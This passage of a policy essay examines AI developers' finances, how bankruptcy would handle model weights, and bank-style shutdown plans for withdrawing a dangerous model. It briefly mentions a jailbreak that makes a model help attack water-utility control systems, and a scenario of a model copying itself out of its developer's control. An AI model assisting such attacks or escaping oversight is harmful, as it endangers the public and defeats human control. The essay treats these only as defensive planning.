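Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, but only $70 billion of the total is due within 12 months (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026). The total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of further computing payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received about $91.6 billion from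 its share offering, before fees, and $26 billion from a separate sale of shares to seven technology companies. It can therefore meet the coming year's commitments from money it already has.

OpenAI has less financial leeway. It expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year and $40 billion next year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). At next year's rate, $130 billion would last a little over three years, provided the company can spend all of it. Neither developer appears close to insolvency, but both depend on future growth.

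### How a fast-growing company can run short of cash

A developer has to reserve computing power long before it knows how much it will sell. Suppose a company has $60 billion in sales this year and expects to double that next year. It signs contracts for $85 billion of computing power for next year and has $25 billion of other costs. If sales double, it makes a profit of $10 billion. If they grow by only half, to $90 billion, it loses $20 billion. Even with 50 percent growth, the company would need new money just after missing its target, when investors have the most reason to hesitate.

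OpenAI had a milder version of this problem in the autumn. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays reports that the company's annualised revenue had stayed near $50 billion for two months, about 20 percent below its internal target. It was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the amount and the valuation it sought. OpenAI replied that it was growing rapidly and that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

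Falling prices add to the risk. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. If competitors keep cutting prices, a developer may have to sell much more to earn the same amount, while its payments under computing contracts stay fixed.

Suppliers can ease a developer's shortage of money by renegotiating. A data centre owner may accept lower payments if the alternative is an empty building. But if the owner has borrowed against the original contract, its lenders bear the shortfall.

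Some of those lenders are investing other people's savings. *After the AI Crash*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper (Ramzanali, 2026), reports that the private credit funds that help finance data centres often raise money from pension funds and insurers. Technology companies have also borrowed at least $120 billion for data centres through separate legal entities, which keeps the debt out of their own accounts. Regulators and the public may therefore learn of a problem late.

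Suppliers also invest in their own customers, which is known as circular financing. Ramzanali cites an $8 billion data centre for Anthropic as one example of how companies become entangled. Two infrastructure companies are building it, J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs are financing it, and Google guarantees the financing while also investing in Anthropic and selling it computing power. If Anthropic stopped paying, Google could lose a customer, part of the value of its Anthropic shares and the money it had guaranteed. Anthropic's November share sale created more links of this kind, because the seven buyers included Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia.

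### Whether a developer could be too big to fail

A bank is "too big to fail" when a government would rather pay to rescue it than face the damage it expects from the bank's collapse. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, applied the phrase to AI companies in a 2024 West Hawaii Today article, *We may face another ‘too big to fail’ scenario*. He compares them with a US bank that grew aggressively from the mid-1970s and became the country's largest commercial and industrial lender. Regulators missed the risks in its lending and had to spend billions when depositors fled. The details match Continental Illinois, whose rescue in 1984 made the phrase famous.

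Frazier warns that an AI developer might collapse financially, or that its model might turn out to have serious flaws after businesses and public services have come to rely on it. In either case, Frazier expects the public to pay. The article bases this warning on bank history and mentions the Dodd–Frank Act only as an inadequate response to that history. Frazier proposes stricter testing, more competition, and requiring public services to keep non-digital procedures for emergencies. This requirement resembles the planning for critical functions in a living will, except that the developer's customers would do the planning.

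In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for the company's financing. The White House ruled out a bailout, and Sam Altman disowned the idea. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that a rescue would happen. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, he argues that OpenAI gains more from seeming too big to fail than it would from an actual rescue. Investors lend more readily to a company they expect the government to protect, and politicians hesitate to withdraw support from an industry that props up the stock market.

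Leicht's precedents come from industry rather than banking. Britain supported the East India Company in the 1770s because the empire depended on the company. The United States helped Lockheed in 1971 to protect defence production, and the carmakers in 2008–2009 largely to protect jobs. OpenAI employs few people by comparison, and a crash would weaken the claim that it was strategically vital. AI is also unpopular with voters. Other companies could reuse the data centres and hire the staff, so much less would go to waste than when a car factory closes.

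The two writers differ mainly on whether the country could lose one developer and keep the benefits of AI. Customers can switch models more easily than a car plant can start making something else, which supports Leicht's position. But Leicht also doubts that the rest of the industry would survive OpenAI's failure, because so many companies have signed deals with it. A government with no loyalty to OpenAI might still want to save OpenAI's suppliers.

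Ramzanali wants Congress to decide before any crash that it will not bail out AI companies, their technology partners or the financial firms that backed them. If Congress did give relief, the public should get something in return, such as shares. Ramzanali also wants Congress to require public disclosure of how companies finance data centres, and to ban circular equity financing if it helped cause the crash. Governments would buy data centres cheaply from insolvent owners and turn them into a public cloud for researchers. Other proposals include more generous unemployment insurance, a new digital regulator and public money for useful AI research that companies stop funding.

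Ramzanali draws on bank law much more than Frazier or Leicht do. Ramzanali argues that Congress wrote Dodd–Frank in a hurry after the crisis and settled for too little, so lawmakers should prepare bolder reforms now. One of these reforms would separate AI development from the ownership of data centres. It is named after the Glass–Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Living wills are not among the paper's main proposals.

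Some of its evidence is already out of date. In March, Ramzanali cited forecasts that Anthropic would make no profit before 2029, but the company made an operating profit in the next quarter. The argument about contagion has held up better than the one about revenue, because the links between companies have multiplied since then. The proposal for a public cloud also leaves open who would get the model weights. A government that bought a bankrupt developer's data centres would get the buildings and chips, but someone else might buy the weights stored on them.

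### What ordinary bankruptcy would do

No leading AI developer has gone through bankruptcy, so while the general bankruptcy rules are well established, how a court would apply them to model weights is partly inference.

A US company can use Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code to reorganise or sell itself as a working business, or Chapter 7 to close. In Chapter 11, its existing managers normally stay in charge, though a court can replace them with a trustee for reasons such as fraud or gross mismanagement. In Chapter 7, a trustee takes over at once and can keep the business running only with the court's permission and for a limited time. A developer whose models still brought in money would almost certainly prefer Chapter 11.

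Customers of a bankrupt AI developer would have less control than they might expect, because the developer can keep, transfer or reject most contracts that both sides still have to perform. A customer usually cannot cancel just because the developer has filed for bankruptcy, even if the contract gives it that right. If the developer rejects the contract, the customer can claim damages, but as an unsecured creditor it may recover only a small part of its loss.

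Congress made an exception for licences of intellectual property, which lets licence holders keep using what they have licensed. A hospital that ran a licensed copy of a model on its own computers could probably keep using it. But most customers send requests to the developer's machines, and the exception does not require a bankrupt company to keep those machines running.

The weights would almost certainly count as the company's property, at least as a trade secret, though whether copyright protects them is unsettled. Under Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, the company or trustee could sell them, usually at auction, after giving notice and getting the court's approval. The buyer can normally take them free of the seller's debts, and a successful appeal rarely undoes a completed sale.

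Lenders may have an advantage at the auction. If the company pledged its weights as security for a $10 billion loan, the lender can usually bid up to $10 billion of that debt instead of cash. A bank or investment fund could end up owning a frontier model it never intended to run, and would probably want to resell it.

A developer might also fail without going to court. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, which had struggled to build a business, and paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its models. A large developer with valuable models would probably attract a similar offer before it ran out of money.

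### Questions that creditors do not have to ask

A bankruptcy trustee's job is to get as much as possible for the people the company owes. Suppose one bidder offers $6 billion for the model's weights and plans to remove the safeguards, while another offers $5 billion and would keep them. The trustee can prefer the lower bid if the higher one might fall through, perhaps because a regulator would block it. But the Bankruptcy Code doesn't require the trustee to consider which buyer would be safer, and creditors could fairly complain that choosing the lower bid for safety reasons had lost them $1 billion.

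Unlike most assets in a bankruptcy, weights can also be sold more than once. If five companies would each pay $2 billion for a copy without exclusive rights, the creditors would get $10 billion instead of $6 billion from a single buyer. The public would then have to trust five owners instead of one, and thieves would have five places to steal the weights from. Destroying the weights might be the safest choice for a dangerous model, but the creditors would get nothing for them.

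Other laws cover parts of this problem. The government can review and block a sale to a foreign buyer on national security grounds, and antitrust agencies can challenge a sale to a competitor. Neither review would establish whether an American buyer from outside the industry could protect the weights. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to companies that have trained or started training very large models, so a buyer that only acquired one might fall outside it.

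Bankruptcy law has a precedent for outside scrutiny. If a company wants to sell customers' personal information in breach of its privacy policy, the court must appoint an independent ombudsman to advise it. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, an ombudsman examined the proposed sale of its customers' data, which eventually went to a nonprofit controlled by the company's co-founder. The same rule could apply to an AI developer's stored conversations with users, but it would not cover the model weights, no matter how dangerous they were.

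Somebody also has to pay for security during the sale. The cost of preserving a bankrupt company's property ranks ahead of ordinary unsecured debts, so guarding the weights should qualify, but that priority helps only while the company has cash. If security and monitoring cost $2 million a day and the company has $150 million free, the money lasts 75 days. If the sale takes 120 days, somebody must find another $90 million or cut the protection. Monitoring users for misuse would be especially likely to be cut, because it brings in no revenue and does little to preserve the price of the weights.

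Abandoning a bankrupt company's property has created safety hazards before. In the early 1980s, the trustee of Quanta Resources, a bankrupt waste-oil company, could not find a buyer for a contaminated site in New York and abandoned it. This ended the 24-hour guard and shut down the fire-suppression system. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards.

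The ruling would help with AI only if such a law existed. A trustee must also follow valid state laws while managing a bankrupt company's property, and the court's halt on creditors' claims does not stop governments from enforcing safety rules, so a state that required developers to guard dangerous weights could enforce that rule during a bankruptcy. Without such a rule, the trustee might not even know which files were dangerous. In the earlier example of the interrupted training run, the half-trained model that could help someone alter a virus might be one unlabelled folder among thousands, and the engineers who knew about it might have left.

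### Where a developer still differs from a bank

Bankruptcy is less dangerous for an AI developer than for a bank because the developer's creditors cannot all demand their money on the same day. A customer who loses confidence can stop buying, which reduces next month's revenue but does not take back cash the company has already spent. Suppliers and lenders mostly have contracts with fixed payment dates. A developer can therefore see trouble coming months ahead, and filing for bankruptcy need not start a panic among its customers.

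An AI developer has no insured depositors. If it goes bankrupt, a customer who has paid for a year's access in advance becomes a creditor, and individual consumers get priority for only a few thousand dollars. The lack of insurance matters more for oversight than for customers' losses. The FDIC studies failing banks closely partly because its own fund would have to repay their depositors. No public body would lose money as directly if an AI developer failed, so none has the same reason to check beforehand where the weights are and who could take them over.

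No agency can also close an AI developer and take control of it over a weekend, as the FDIC can with a bank. Title II of the Dodd–Frank Act covers only financial companies, and an AI developer would not qualify however large its debts were. Its managers would normally choose when to file for bankruptcy and would keep running the company afterward. Unless they had already agreed on a plan with the government, officials who wanted to secure the model weights that quickly would have to persuade them, go to court or improvise, as the Commerce Department did in June.

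## Which features of living wills transfer to AI

Several features of a living will would be useful to an AI developer even without deposit insurance or an agency that could take over the company. The table assesses six of them. The verdicts rest on judgement, since nobody has yet tried a full living will on an AI developer.

| Feature | What it does for a bank | AI version | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
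| Map of services and dependencies | Identifies the services that must continue and what they need | A list of every copy of the model, the products that use it and the customers who cannot do without it | Whole |
| Indicators with a fixed route for escalation | Get bad news to directors while they can still act | Test results and security alerts that must reach a named person by a deadline | Altered |
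| Resources set aside beforehand | Absorb losses and keep subsidiaries open | Computing power, staff and cash for carrying out the plan | Altered, except for loss absorption, which does not transfer |
| Outside review with penalties | Lets regulators reject a weak plan | Fast checks for each new model, with limits on growth if the plan is inadequate | Altered |
| Rehearsed capabilities | Show whether staff can do what the plan requires | Switching the model off for real | Whole |
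| Public summary with a confidential part | Informs outsiders without exposing business secrets | Public instructions for customers, with security details kept private | Altered |

### Knowing who depends on the model

In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was close to collapse, and Federal Reserve officials did not know how large or widespread its trades were. Zhang explains that the fund had told its lenders and trading partners very little. Officials concluded that a forced sale would hurt the wider market, and fourteen firms put in $3.6 billion to avoid one. A living will makes a bank collect this kind of information about its trades before a crisis.

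An AI developer can map its own systems in much the same way, but its customers are harder to trace. A bank must check who its customers are, but an AI developer may sell access to a software company whose scheduling product runs in 300 hospitals, none of which appears in the developer's records. The developer could require such resellers to report which of their customers run essential services. Its contracts should also let it restrict or withdraw a model without notice, because otherwise a customer could treat an emergency withdrawal as a breach.

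The map transfers in full because drawing it doesn't require measuring how dangerous a model is. The exception is a model with downloadable weights, because its developer cannot know who is running it.

### Getting a warning to someone who can act

The largest US bank groups base some of their triggers on forecasts of the capital and cash they would need in bankruptcy. Gould (2026), the Comptroller of the Currency, used to check such forecasts for banks and found that they relied heavily on assumptions. AI developers have even less to base a numerical trigger on.

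The escalation route carries over better than the numbers. Suppose a researcher reports a serious jailbreak at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. The engineer on duty has one hour to try to reproduce it. If the engineer succeeds or is unsure, the head of safety must hear about it within another hour, then decide whether to restrict the model, withdraw it or leave it running, and explain the decision in writing. If nobody answers, the model automatically switches to a restricted mode. The automatic switch matters because people miss messages, as the Australian agency did with OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach.

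*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the deadlines several governments have set for reporting incidents. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. A company could meet all of these reporting deadlines before anyone has decided whether to stop the model, so it needs its own, shorter deadlines for that decision.

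### What to set aside

Regulators expect the largest bank groups to estimate how much capital and cash their main subsidiaries would need to stay open while the parent company went through bankruptcy. An AI developer has nothing that can absorb deaths or leaked weights the way a bank's capital absorbs financial losses, but it can set aside the resources it needs to carry out its shutdown plan.

Suppose customers send a model 10 million requests an hour, of which 400,000 come from hospitals, utilities and other essential services. The older model that would replace it has spare computing power for 1.5 million. It could immediately take all the essential requests and 1.1 million others. Everyone else would have to wait a few hours while engineers loaded the older model onto the withdrawn model's chips. The reserve only has to cover those hours, so it could be fairly small. But idle chips earn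 nothing, and a developer short of computing power would be tempted to sell the spare capacity, so somebody outside the company should check that it is still there.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, suggests that a developer post a bond, or buy a similar form of insurance, and forfeit it if one of its triggers occurred and it failed to act. The bond would have to be large. In the earlier example of two competing developers, continuing was worth up to $5 billion more than pausing, so the threat of losing $1 billion would not have changed either company's decision. A bond also gives a company a reason to choose triggers that it will probably never reach, so it would work only if someone else approved the triggers.

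### Review that keeps up with the models

Bank regulators review living wills too slowly for the same schedule to work for AI. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations* (2026) announced feedback on 29 September 2026 on plans that banks had submitted in October 2025.

Reviewers can also be unfair. Gould complains that in 2016 the agencies rejected living wills based on expectations they had never published, nine months after the groups had filed. Regulators could easily repeat that mistake with AI, where there are fewer agreed standards to publish.

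One solution would be to split the review. Perhaps once every two years, officials would examine the arrangements that rarely change, such as who can order a withdrawal and how engineers cut off access. For each major new model, the developer would submit a few pages covering the model's essential users, its proposed replacement and the results of the latest drill, and officials would have ten working days to object.

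The penalty would need to change too. The last resort with banks is a forced sale, which may not make a dangerous model safer. A better penalty would be to bar the developer from releasing a more capable model, or from adding customers to the current one, until its plan was adequate. This would limit how many people come to depend on a model the developer cannot safely withdraw. A regulator would need a law authorizing it to impose this penalty.

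### Rehearsing with the real switch

A bank cannot close temporarily as a test, because its depositors might panic. Regulators have to test parts of the process instead, for example by asking staff to produce the records a buyer would need. The FDIC planned to test capabilities at some large banks in early 2026. Gould objected that this involved the agency in the everyday business of banks that other regulators supervise.

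AI developers have an advantage over banks in running drills, because they can warn customers and then switch a model off for an hour. If a withdrawal has ten independent steps that each work 98 percent of the time, the whole procedure works about 82 percent of the time (0.98¹⁰). If drills help staff raise each step to 99.9 percent, the total rises to about 99 percent. Drills may also uncover forgotten copies of the model, such as one in a test system that keeps answering requests after the main service has stopped.

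### What to publish

In the public section of its 2022 living will, which Zhang quotes, Silicon Valley Bank described its own failure as unlikely and said the plan offered several ways to resolve the bank with little disruption. Depositors could do almost nothing with that information. This matters less for people with insured deposits, who can usually leave everything to the FDIC.

Customers of an AI developer would have to act themselves, so they need a more specific public summary. It should name the likely replacement model and explain how the company would contact them, how much notice they could expect, and how they could retrieve their data. The developer should keep other details confidential, including where it stores the weights and exactly how much suspicious activity sets off an alert, since an attacker who knew that level could stay just below it.

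Mengesha proposes a similar division for a whole industry. A public authority would maintain a registry of scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had committed. The scenarios could be public, but only the authority and the organisations involved would see the plans. Registry staff would compare the plans to find gaps, so they might notice if four developers were all relying on one another to take their customers.

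### What developers have prepared so far

Most of what developers have published, including the twelve policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is about preventing an emergency. Mengesha credits leading developers with setting clear internal triggers and naming who makes decisions, but thinks they assume prevention will work. In one of Mengesha's scenarios, a model copies itself out of the company's control but fails to improve itself. The frameworks have no explicit procedure for this, and the people who need to cooperate might be discussing it for the first time during a crisis.

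Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, who support such frameworks, also treat them as mainly preventive. They compare the frameworks to the four phases of China's emergency system: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. The frameworks fit the first two. In the paper's fire analogy, they are closer to fire-resistant building codes than to fire escapes, while a shutdown plan would be a fire escape.

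Chinese guidelines issued in September 2025 cover all four phases for generative AI services and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. But they are only guidance, and Chinese rules so far deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, also found that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments. These are overall grades, so they do not show whether a company could withdraw a model overnight.

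*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. Graders could use a similar list to assess shutdown plans separately. It might cover when the company last switched off its main model in a drill, how many essential users it failed to reach, and whether anyone outside the company saw the results.

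Companies may not do this work without pressure. Mengesha argues that a developer pays the full cost of preparing for an emergency while everyone shares the benefit. Managers may also prefer vague plans, because precise commitments leave them less room to negotiate with regulators and respond to competitors.

### British rules for suppliers to banks

Some technology companies already have a legal duty to plan for ending a service. The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. A designated supplier must map the people and systems behind its most important services and plan for an orderly end to each one, including transferring the service to someone else and returning customers' data. It must also test scenarios and report incidents in stages, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now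 Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Regulators can have an outside expert review the supplier.

The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* names them as European or British units of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added five more in November, including the asset manager BlackRock and the data company Bloomberg. None of the six companies named here is mainly a developer of frontier models, but Google's cloud business shares a parent company with Google DeepMind.

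The rules may therefore reach some AI models indirectly. If a British bank uses a model through a designated cloud company, that company might have to include the model in its plans. But the Financial Conduct Authority's notice, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, limits oversight to the resilience of services for UK financial firms. The regulators would not oversee hospitals, training runs or the custody of weights.

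The Treasury could designate an AI developer directly, and the existing rules would apply at once. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* reports that a parliamentary committee asked the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, and that the European Union's equivalent rules cover 19 technology suppliers. In April, the Bank of England decided against new AI-specific rules, but a group it works with was studying banks' dependence on a few model providers (TLT, *The Bank of England and PRA set out plans for safe AI*).

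Designation would give an AI developer a map, drills and outside review fairly quickly. But the rules exist to keep services running, and a regulator who cared only about banks might be reluctant to see a dangerous model switched off if banks relied on it. The Treasury would need to combine designation with a separate duty on the developer to be able to shut its models down.

### The charge that living wills fail even for banks

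Copying living wills for AI makes little sense if they do not work for banks. Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse both had plans when they failed in 2023, and the authorities followed neither. Zhang thinks authorities will usually not follow the plans, because at the start of a panic they cannot tell whether one bank is in trouble or all of them are. Silicon Valley Bank had unusually many uninsured deposits, which suggested an isolated case, but rising interest rates had reduced the value of every bank's bonds.

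A new procedure could have caused a recession if it failed. Officials knew that rescues had worked before, and wealthy investors were publicly demanding one. Zhang therefore expects officials to avoid any tool that nobody has used in a real crisis. Each time they choose a rescue instead, investors have more reason to expect another.

The Swiss case suggests that approving a plan does not solve this problem. A year before Credit Suisse collapsed, the Swiss regulator called the bank's emergency plans "effective and ready to implement". The authorities still chose the sale to UBS, which the central bank supported with $108 billion. Gould quotes the finance minister at the time as saying that following the plan would have been legal but would have caused considerable economic damage.

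Some supporters argue that writing a living will is useful even if nobody follows it, because a bank may simplify its business once it sees how hard it would be to close. Zhang doubts this, because large banks file repeatedly and the work becomes a routine expense. Zhang proposes using the process on large banks that are not quite too big to fail, so that officials can practise when a mistake would do less damage.

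Gould, who helped write several living wills, makes a different criticism, that they are the product of a huge compliance exercise and too long for anyone to consult in an emergency. In the speech, Gould also cites an estimate by the law professor Michael Ohlrogge that resolving failed banks has cost at least $45 billion more than necessary over fifteen years. Gould worries that planning contributed to this but offers no direct evidence. Gould would let bank groups file every five to ten years and have the FDIC work on its own ability to sell a failed bank.

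In June 2026, FDIC chair Travis Hill proposed replacing banks' long narratives with rapid access to the operational data that officials need during a failure (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform*). For example, a buyer deciding on Saturday whether to take over a bank's deposits needs an accurate list of those deposits much more than a description of the bank's strategy.

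Bautzer (2026), in *Why watering down resolution plans is a bad idea*, opposes weakening the plans, writing that "Bank failures are inevitable; banking crises are not". The bank failures of 2023 are also weaker evidence against planning than they seem. Silicon Valley Bank's plan was its first, and the FDIC's inspector general later found that the agency was not ready to resolve large regional banks consistently well, which could be a reason to prepare more.

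Even Zhang sees a use for making some decisions in advance. In 1974, German authorities closed Herstatt Bank at the end of the German working day, when it was still morning in New York. Banks that had already paid Herstatt in German marks never received the dollars it owed them. If the authorities had waited a few hours, the dollar payments could have gone through. Zhang suggests that a plan with a fixed closing time could help in such a case.

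The critics object mainly to long documents and untried procedures, and an AI developer could avoid both. Its plan could be a few pages of instructions, supported by data that staff keep up to date. Developers could also practise easily, because they regularly retire old models. A company that retires four a year could use its emergency procedure each time, starting with little-used models and plenty of notice, then trying busier ones at a few hours' notice.

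Fear may also affect AI shutdowns differently from bank resolutions, because it may depend on how long a model has been in use. US officials had no tested procedure when they forced Fable offline in June, but the model was only three days old. If it had been in use for a year and hospitals and banks had depended on it, the officials might have hesitated as much as bank regulators did in 2023. The developer therefore needs to practise shutdowns most with the models that have been in use longest.

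### A plan for withdrawing one widely used model

Suppose the model from the earlier example, which handles 10 million requests an hour, runs only on the servers of its developer and two cloud companies. An outside researcher reports a way to make it help an unskilled attacker break into the control systems of water utilities. The figures that follow are illustrative, and a real company would adjust them after its drills.

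The safety officer on duty can withdraw the model without asking anyone, and a deputy has the same power if the officer is unavailable. The chief executive gets a call immediately but cannot cancel the order. Restarting the model requires both a board committee and an outside reviewer to agree. The company cannot punish an officer for a false alarm made in good faith.

The officer asks two testers to try the researcher's method 20 times. If it works once and engineers cannot block it within four hours, the model has to go offline. If all 20 attempts fail, the testers continue for another two hours, because a method that works one time in ten still has about a 12 percent chance of failing 20 times in a row. If they are still unsure after that, the officer treats the report as true. If the company's logs contain signs that someone is already using the method in an attack, the officer does not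 wait for the tests.

The order of the steps matters because most of the risk comes from unknown users and most of the disruption would fall on known ones.

| Time after the decision | Step |
|---|---|
| Within 15 minutes | Engineers block requests about industrial control systems, stop new accounts and prevent AI agents from starting new tasks |
| Within 1 hour | Staff telephone essential users, the cloud companies and the government's contact point |
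| Within 2 hours | Engineers cut off the general public and unverified businesses, and move as many as possible to the older model |
| Within 6 hours | Essential users finish moving to the older model, agents save their work, and the withdrawn model stops completely |
| Within 24 hours | Engineers confirm that no copy is still running, and the company publishes an explanation |

In an active attack, the company would skip the gradual steps and cut everyone off at once, and any essential user that had not yet moved would have to work by hand. Otherwise, the officer can choose the exact hour within these limits. The plan lists times to avoid, such as shift changes at hospitals, just as Herstatt's regulators should have considered the time in New York. Before any of this, testers must confirm that the researcher's method does not also work on the older model.

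Different users need different kinds of notice. A hospital should get a call from someone who can answer questions, on a number that staff verify every three months. Software companies should get an email and an automatic error message identifying the replacement, and their contracts require them to alert their own essential customers within 30 minutes. The public can see a notice when they open the app. None of these messages describes the researcher's method, because some recipients would still have access to the AI when the message arrived.

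Once the model is off, engineers keep one encrypted copy of the weights for investigators, on a machine with no network connection, and delete all the others, including those held by the cloud companies. Three people, one from outside the company, hold parts of the key, and any two can open the copy. The company has already paid a year's storage and security costs into a separate trust, which should keep the weights protected if the company runs out of money.

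The model can return only after the developer has changed it or its safeguards. Outside testers then try the original method and close variations 3,000 times. If every attempt fails, they can be 95 percent confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than about 0.1 percent of the time. This is weak evidence about new attacks, so a separate team gets two weeks to invent some. The board committee and the outside reviewer read both sets of results, and nobody responsible for sales has a vote.

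The company restores access in stages, to 1 percent of users first, to 10 percent after two days, and to everyone after a week. Essential users return last, since they already have a replacement that works and a second withdrawal would disrupt them most. If the model has not met the conditions after 90 days, the company retires it permanently, and the board decides whether to keep the sealed copy for investigators or destroy it.
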